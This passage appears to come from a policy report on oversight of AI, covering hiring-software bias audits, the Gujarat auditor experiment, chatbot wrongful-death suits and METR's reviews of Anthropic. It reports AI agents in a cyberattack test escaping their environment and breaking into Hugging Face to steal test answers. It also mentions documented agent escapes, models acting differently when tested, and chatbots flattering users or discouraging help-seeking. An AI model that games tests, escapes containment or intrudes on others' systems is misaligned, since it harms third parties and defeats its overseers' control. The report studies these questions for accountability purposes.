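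The bond insurers already had a regulator. In April 2007 New York's insurance department let MBIA's insurance company pay its parent a special dividend of $500 million. By February 2008, MBIA had needed to raise $2.5 billion in new capital within two months. Dinallo told Congress that relying entirely on rating agencies was not prudent, and suggested that regulators analyse the insurers' risks themselves.

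Dodd-Frank gave the SEC a dedicated office to oversee rating agencies. In 2023 issuers were still paying for their own ratings, and SEC staff were still finding weaknesses in how the agencies managed conflicts of interest.

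## Audits of hiring software in New York, and an experiment on who pays the auditor

New York City was the first government to require bias audits of commercial AI. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The audited company chooses and pays its auditor, as with credit ratings before 2008. But employers must publish the results, and students, researchers and state officials have examined them, so this is the best-documented audit requirement for AI.

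### How the audit measures bias

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties for employers that use hiring software. They must have an independent auditor test the software every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the software. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

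The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the software passes to the next stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. If the software gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose an employer's software sorts 400 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
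|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 0.70 |

Women overall have a selection rate of 42.5%, compared with 50% for men, so their impact ratio is 0.85. Black applicants overall also have a ratio of 0.85, but the ratio for Black women is only 0.70. Because the separate ratios for sex and race don't show this larger gap, the law also requires ratios for combinations of the two.

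Under a rule of thumb from federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose software had a ratio of 0.3 would comply as long as it published that figure. Rejected applicants might then use the figure in a federal lawsuit.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers software only if it replaces human judgment or "substantially" assists it. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. One bases 40% of its decision on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score and the interview 35% each, so it doesn't need one, because the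 score no longer outweighs every other factor. Outsiders can't see these weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's judgment about whether its software is covered.

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study run at Cornell University, shows how little outsiders can learn as a result. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, and only 11 employers had published both. Most of the employers were companies that hire Cornell graduates, and 124 of the 391 had no New York vacancies at the time. Even among the 267 with vacancies there, only 14 had posted an audit.

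An employer among the other 95% might have posted no audit because it didn't use such software or had decided that the law didn't cover it. It might also have been waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases, so they can't tell whether the employer was breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study had published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that it didn't need an audit.

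The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry told interviewers that many hiring tools, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Several audit firms also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

Selective publication could produce this pattern. If half of all audits had bad results, and employers published every good audit but only one bad audit in 20, about 95% of the published audits would be good. The Cornell researchers could not prove this was happening. Some employers may have fixed or dropped biased tools before publishing anything.

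But employers have a motive to withhold bad results. Failing to publish would cost an employer at most $547,500 a year, if the city counted one violation a day, while publishing could provide evidence for a much more expensive discrimination case. Lawyers for hacked companies discouraged written reports for the same reason. Liability should give employers a reason to find and remove bias, but when they must publish the results, it also gives them a reason not to look for it.

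The law may still have changed what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using the tools even without enforcement. One employer told the Cornell team that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Dropping the tools reduces bias from software, but the recruiters who take over may be biased too, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human decisions.

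### City staff found one problem where state auditors found 17

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on the first two years of enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. According to the Comptroller, city staff did not use the formal workbook they had for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though they could have.

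The state auditors did not prove that all 17 were violations. But the review covered only companies that had published an audit, and these were probably among the more conscientious employers.

The department mostly waited for complaints and received few. State auditors tested the city's telephone helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Better call handling would only partly solve the problem, because applicants rarely know whether software rejected them, let alone whether the law covers that software.

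The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and consult technical experts. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. The Comptroller's office concluded that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas the Cornell researchers had believed that the law gave it no such power.

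The department has since become more ambitious. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took charge in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. With more staff, the department could catch more of the flaws in published audits, but it will find it harder to prove that an employer that published nothing should have had an audit.

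### Four kinds of oversight theatre

An audit requirement can create a false appearance of control in four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

An applicant who has heard of Local Law 144 may assume that somebody has audited the hiring software when nobody has, because the employer decided that the law doesn't apply. A clearer rule about coverage would help. The Cornell researchers would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result.

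An audit may also be too narrow. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit doesn't cover age, so it would not have detected this. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audits in the Cornell study omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list demographic coverage and data reliability among the law's problems, although their company sells software for complying with it.

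A captured auditor tests the right things but reports what the client wants to hear, usually to keep the client's business. The remedy is to change who chooses and pays the auditor.

Finally, an employer may ignore an accurate audit. Nothing in Local Law 144 stops an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.5 and continuing to use the software. A better auditor would make no difference, because the law sets no consequence for a bad result.

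In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power offers a broader theory of why audits turn into rituals. Britain had by then extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argues that auditors often can't judge the work itself, such as how well a university teaches, so they check its procedures and records instead. Organisations respond by producing good records. Some leave the audit to a compliance office while everyone else carries on as before, which Power calls decoupling. Others rearrange their work around whatever the auditors measure, which he calls colonisation. In both cases the audit reassures people, and when a scandal exposes a bad audit, the usual response is to demand more of them.

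Power's account doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Writers on "audit washing", a term modelled on greenwashing, are more concerned with what companies gain from a weak audit. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that AI audits without clear standards can give false assurance and hide the harms they are supposed to reveal. In 1969 the psychologist Donald Campbell made the related point that administrators whose careers depend on a programme's success have a reason to prevent an honest evaluation of it. An employer that would rather not know its impact ratios is in a similar position.

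Power's theory fits some of the New York evidence. The Cornell team collected 13 different audit reports, mostly tables with little explanation, and judged that none would help an applicant decide whether to apply. But the theory is hard to prove wrong, because a critic can call the result decoupling if an audit leaves the work unchanged and colonisation if the work changes. The theory also gives little guidance on how to design an audit that works. An experiment with pollution auditors in India provides better evidence on that question.

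### The same auditors under different rules

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors could lose their certification for false reports, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

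Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of these plants for a package of four changes, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
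- A common pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover proper measurements. Other plants paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

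The researchers also sent engineers to repeat readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would look acceptable without looking too good.

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new one. The reform therefore changed how existing auditors behaved, and did not just replace bad auditors with good ones.

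About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system accounted for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings.

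The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is consistent with how the regulator punished violations. It issued a closure warning or had the electricity cut off in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. Honest audits changed what plants did mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

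Because the four changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that results could fade after two years, for instance if the engineers who repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors. Under the new system, about 30% of plants submitted no report each year, much the same as before.

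The experiment strongly supports Weil's objection to letting AI developers hire their own certifiers. It is also evidence against reading Power as saying that audits will always be empty rituals, because a regulator turned one such ritual into a useful check by changing the auditors' incentives.

### Re-checking a model is harder than re-checking smoke

New York could copy most of the Gujarat system by charging employers a fee, assigning the auditors itself, and having a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios. The arithmetic is easy to repeat, but a second auditor working from an employer's spreadsheet would miss whatever the employer had left out. Gujarat's engineers, by contrast, took their own samples from the plant. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that employers can exclude certain periods from the data if they disclose this. The city's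 rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's model.

Unless New York City set a minimum ratio, accurate audits would also have less effect there than in Gujarat, where a plant could lose its electricity over a bad reading.

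Safety is harder to measure at frontier developers than pollution was in Gujarat. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and both sets of inspectors used the same equipment and procedures. Many safety claims about a frontier model concern how it tends to behave across many situations, including some that nobody has tried. There is no agreed unit for a tendency to deceive users, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, so two honest and competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions.

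Gujarat's auditors earned more when their readings matched the engineers', and the surest way to match them was to measure properly. If nobody knows the right answer, paying auditors for accuracy could backfire, because the surest way to match another auditor is to run the same standard tests. Both auditors would then miss the same faults, as the rating agencies and bond guarantors did before 2008.

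A model is in one respect easier to check than a factory, because a developer can keep an exact copy of it and let a second team repeat the first team's tests, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. Re-checks would therefore work best for narrow claims, such as how often a model refuses a particular kind of dangerous request, or whether a developer's published test results are correct.

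Random assignment would need adjusting too. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. An AI auditor might also need months to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has a lot to learn about each client. An outside body could appoint an AI auditor for several years and pay it from a common pool, so that the developer could not replace it after a bad report. This would go further than AI bills that only require auditors to be independent. Gujarat already had certification, limits on how long an auditor could keep a client, and penalties for false reports, but its auditors still misreported 29% of readings.

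## AI lawsuits: chatbot deaths and the break-in at Hugging Face

New York employers could avoid an audit by deciding that the law didn't cover them. A company facing a lawsuit can't opt out, because a court can order it to hand over documents and pay for the harm it caused. Two very different recent situations have tested what liability can do by itself. Dozens of people have sued over deaths and mental illness that they blame on chatbots. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers, which did little provable damage but pointed to a much larger danger.

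### From one lawsuit to 33

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The company's Character.AI app lets people talk to artificial characters. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after allegedly becoming obsessed with one of the app's chatbots. In January 2026 all the parties agreed to settle her case, along with four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They did not announce the terms.

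Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* describes how he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and alleges that it discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI replied that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025). OpenAI also cited risk factors he already had and Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

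In February 2026 a California court consolidated 12 cases against OpenAI before one judge in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, among the first eight cases. In July the families' lawyers told the judge to expect at least 50 cases, in litigation that could last years (Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By December 1 there were 33.

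Some victims had no connection to OpenAI. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. A state suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal suit concerns whether it contributed to his. In April a judge refused to pause the federal suit (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

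### Is a chatbot a product?

The families want courts to treat ChatGPT as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product, whereas a company that provides a service is usually liable only if it was careless. Even under strict liability, the families must show that a defect caused the harm. In California, though, once a plaintiff has shown that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

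Character Technologies argued that its app was software and so not a product. On May 21, 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case continue. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that the court treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas its characters expressed. Product liability could therefore cover a failure to check users' ages but not a character's opinion about death.

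This line is hard to draw for a chatbot. If a model agrees with whatever a distressed user believes, the agreement appears only in its words, which look like ideas. But the model is that agreeable because of how the developer chose to train it, which looks like design.

The Florida ruling only allowed Garcia's case to proceed. It doesn't bind California's courts, and the case settled before a trial or an appeal. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service, and this was still a central dispute in San Francisco on December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). More than two years after Garcia sued, the main cases have produced settlements but no verdict.

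Even if the families win this argument, they must still prove causation, which they can't do with statistics. In October 2025 OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users. Worldwide, about nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, so a group that large would have roughly 72,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would cause another 720 deaths a year, but few of those families could prove that their relative's death was one of them. Nor would any court credit OpenAI with the 720 lives saved if ChatGPT lowered the rate by 1%.

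The best evidence in each case is therefore the transcript of the person's conversations with the chatbot. In the Raine case, OpenAI submitted the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot judge whether they support its defence.

### What the companies changed, and why

Both companies made their products safer for teenagers after the first suits, or at least tried to.

| Date | Change | What had recently happened |
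|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds suicide-prevention messages and stricter content limits for minors | Garcia sues |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families sue |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raines sue; Adam's father and Garcia testify to the Senate |
| October 2025 | OpenAI appoints a council of experts on well-being | California passes a law on companion chatbots |
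| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages to apply teenage restrictions | Seven more suits against OpenAI in November |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o, the model that many suits blame, from ChatGPT | The same suits |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced the companies. OpenAI published its first plans for new safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and Character.AI responded to Garcia's suit just as quickly. But the companies may have been responding mostly to the news coverage, since both suits made national news immediately and no court had ordered either company to pay anything.

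Publicity can be enough to make a company change its chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, days after users began complaining and months before the Raines sued. Meta was not a defendant in either family's case, but it restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers in August 2025, after Reuters exposed its internal rules and a senator began an inquiry.

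Legislators probably had more influence than lawsuits on the strictest change, Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors. The company announced the ban a year after Garcia sued, but one day after senators introduced their bill. In the announcement, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. That explanation fits the dates, but it isn't decisive, because a defendant has good reason not to admit that a lawsuit forced it to act.

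The removal of GPT-4o is the weakest evidence that the lawsuits had an effect. OpenAI had tried to remove the model in early August 2025, before the Raines sued, and restored it within days because users protested. When it finally removed GPT-4o, it said only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

But the lawsuits also contributed to publicity and legislation by giving journalists and senators names, transcripts and witnesses. This probably sped up the changes more than the damages that either company expected to pay. It is unclear how many deaths the changes have prevented. Parental controls, for example, don't protect a teenager whose parents never turn them on.

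State governments have sued on grounds that don't require proving what caused each death. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite warnings from whistleblowers and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Florida had already sued in June, and in September it asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

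When a company misleads consumers, a state can usually seek penalties without showing that a particular misleading statement caused a particular injury. But suits over broken safety promises may lead developers to promise less, just as hacked companies learned not to ask for written reports.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers around the world download. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

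Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it. It had been testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. About 700 agents took part, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* (Rosanes, 2026).

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and said he strongly believed the company had meant no harm. He did not sue. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models had done. He wanted the computing power to help build cyber defences, and the records so that others in the industry could study the attack.

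OpenAI answered on July 25 that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers. It later paused training of its latest models for two weeks to make its research systems more secure, and on August 26 it published a 37-page account of the incident. The next section covers a separate analysis that outside investigators published the same day.

### What Hugging Face would have to prove

Suppose a company in Hugging Face's position did sue under California law. It had spent $1 million on investigators, staff time and replacing credentials, and had no contract with the developer that covered the break-in.

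Causation would be the easiest part to prove, because the developer has admitted that its models carried out the break-in. Without that admission, the victim might not have known whom to sue. The developer could still argue that it should pay less because the victim's poor security was partly to blame.

The victim would also have a good argument that the developer was at fault. By May 2026, the evaluation group METR had documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which AI agents misbehaved, including escapes from test environments. A developer running a hacking test in July should therefore have foreseen that its agents might get out. The developer could reply that its containment was as good as anyone else's, but a similar defence failed for the owner of the tugboat without a radio.

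Duty is harder to establish, because people in California generally owe strangers reasonable care, but not always when the only loss is financial. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income from the gas company, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A company whose files the agents read but did not alter might face the same objection. The court also held in 2003 that unwanted electronic messages were not a trespass unless they damaged a computer or interfered with how it worked.

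California's computer crime law deals with this problem by letting the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, which would be much of the $1 million. But the law applies only to someone who knowingly gained or caused access without permission, so the victim would have to show that people at the developer knew what the agents were doing or deliberately avoided finding out.

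So both of the victim's claims could fail. The computer crime law covers the loss but requires knowledge. The victim could sue for negligence without proving knowledge, but that claim may not cover the loss.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 helps plaintiffs a little. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can no longer escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This is consistent with the general legal principle, described in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* (Li, 2026), that an AI agent is a tool whose actions belong to its owner. But the law only removes that defense, and the plaintiff still has to prove everything else, including what the developer's staff knew.

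### Small damages, large danger

If the company won, it would receive about $1 million, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. But the company supplies software to much of the AI industry, and agents able to break into it might, with a different goal, have tampered with that software and harmed thousands of its users.

If a break-in like this did $1 million of damage 999 times out of 1,000 and $1 trillion the other time, the expected harm would be about $1 billion per break-in. If precautions costing $200 million would prevent the break-in, society should want the developer to take them.

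A developer that could pay the full $1 trillion would agree, because without the precautions it would expect to pay about $1 billion in damages, even though the usual award is tiny. Small awards for near misses are therefore no problem when the developer can also pay for the disaster. But if it has only $50 billion, its expected payment falls to about $51 million ($50 million for the disaster and $1 million for the ordinary cases), and the precautions no longer look worthwhile. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again, and a court that waits for the disaster can't fix it. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in near-miss cases, a remedy discussed in the section on compulsory insurance.

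This calculation also assumes that every victim sues. Hugging Face wanted computing power and information more than compensation, and a company in the AI industry may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI changed its research systems anyway, so fear of owing Hugging Face damages can't be the main explanation. Embarrassment, government attention and alarm at what had happened all seem more likely reasons.

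### An outsider sues instead

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the break-in. LASST did not own the computers involved, so it relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private plaintiffs to challenge unlawful or unfair business practices if they have lost money or property themselves. LASST says it meets this requirement because responding to the incident diverted its staff and resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

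LASST alleges that OpenAI disabled safeguards against hacking and gave its agents tasks that they couldn't solve as intended. It argues that employees or officers caused the break-in knowingly or through "willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

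LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from knowingly causing such access again. After a near miss, an injunction has a big advantage over damages because its value doesn't depend on how much harm occurred. But an order against "knowingly" breaking into computers would add little to existing law unless the court also specified how OpenAI must test its agents. Judges would then be writing safety rules for frontier AI, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

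The attorneys general also cite OpenAI's admissions about the incident in their October complaints, and Iowa's complaint includes a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. If that claim succeeds, a state could punish dangerous testing even when the victim has lost little and doesn't want to sue.

### Contracts that cap what a vendor owes

Unlike many of OpenAI's business customers, Hugging Face had not signed away its right to full damages for a break-in. AI vendors' standard contracts commonly limit what the vendor owes a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

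Suppose a travel agency pays $40,000 a year for a model that answers customers' questions. The model gives wrong visa advice, and the agency has to refund $1 million of holidays. Under the cap, it can recover at most $40,000 from the vendor, or 4% of its loss. The vendor may be worth billions, but it has the same incentive to prevent this customer's losses as a firm with only $40,000 in assets. If the same fault hits 1,000 similar agencies, they lose $1 billion and the vendor owes at most $40 million.

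There is a reasonable case for such caps. The agency chose to let a model give visa advice without a person checking it, and the vendor can't price each customer's use separately. If vendors had to accept unlimited liability, they would charge careful customers more to cover careless ones. But the agency can't inspect the model or fix its flaws. CSIS argues that the caps push the remaining risk from vendors to the businesses that use their models, and from those businesses to consumers.

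A cap can't bind someone who never agreed to it. A traveller who missed a wedding because of the bad advice could still try to sue the vendor, and so could a stranger whose network the vendor's agents broke into. In this respect, strangers have stronger legal rights than business customers, though, as Shavell pointed out, they can't punish a dangerous company by buying less.

### Europe makes software a product

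The European Union has settled by legislation much of what the San Francisco court is still deciding. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive, which still covers older products, left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

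Under the new directive, a developer is strictly liable if its defective product causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, or damage to property or data that the victim doesn't use for work. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If the technology is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either one, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can't use a contract to limit its liability to the victim.

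A European family with a case like the Raines' would therefore start in a stronger position, but could still face a problem similar to the Florida court's. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. Developers may argue that a chatbot's answers are information too. Because they often update their models, they may also dispute when a chatbot reached the market. A model released in 2025 falls under the old rules unless the developer has since modified it substantially.

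The directive would not help a European Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, could have helped by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If someone else's AI agents break into a company's systems, the company must therefore rely on ordinary national negligence law, and usually has to prove what went wrong at the developer.

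## Outside reviews of frontier developers in 2026: what the reviewers could see

People usually sue an AI developer only after something has gone wrong, but an outside reviewer can look inside the company while there is still time to make changes. The most detailed published reviews of frontier developers in 2026 probably came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

In its most ambitious review, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a developer whose models help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities before anyone is prepared for them.

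### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The reviewers held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

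Anthropic also shared scores for models it had not released. Outsiders who watch only product launches can't tell when the company is already using a stronger model internally. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The reviewers neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

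Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main calculation used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

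Interviews and surveys alone would have given a very different impression. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and the experiment may fail.

Outsiders can check little of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR warns at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to rely on METR's judgment "much more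 than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes the report.

Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this made the work harder to check. Anyone worried that AI research is moving too fast has good reason to want such information withheld, but readers can't tell which redactions serve that purpose and which spare the company embarrassment. People have still drawn large conclusions from the redacted work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development, less than a year away.

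### Just under a factor of two

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

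The public wording was literally consistent with 1.97, but the measurements were far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was more clearly below the threshold than it was.

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

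Five days after that review appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The review may have prompted the statement, but a company about to sell shares has its own legal reasons to disclose risks.

The previous risk report, from February, fared worse. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too vaguely worded to reveal much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and other evidence that had since appeared supported it. A pass-or-fail certificate could not have shown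 that the conclusion was right but the argument for it was poor.

### Different terms each time

Anthropic's power over what METR published varied from one review to the next, as did the evidence it provided.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | 10 working days of access to the model, 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and one interview | Could review and edit METR's draft |
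| October 20 | Misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto publication or redact |
| November 5 | Research acceleration | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information |
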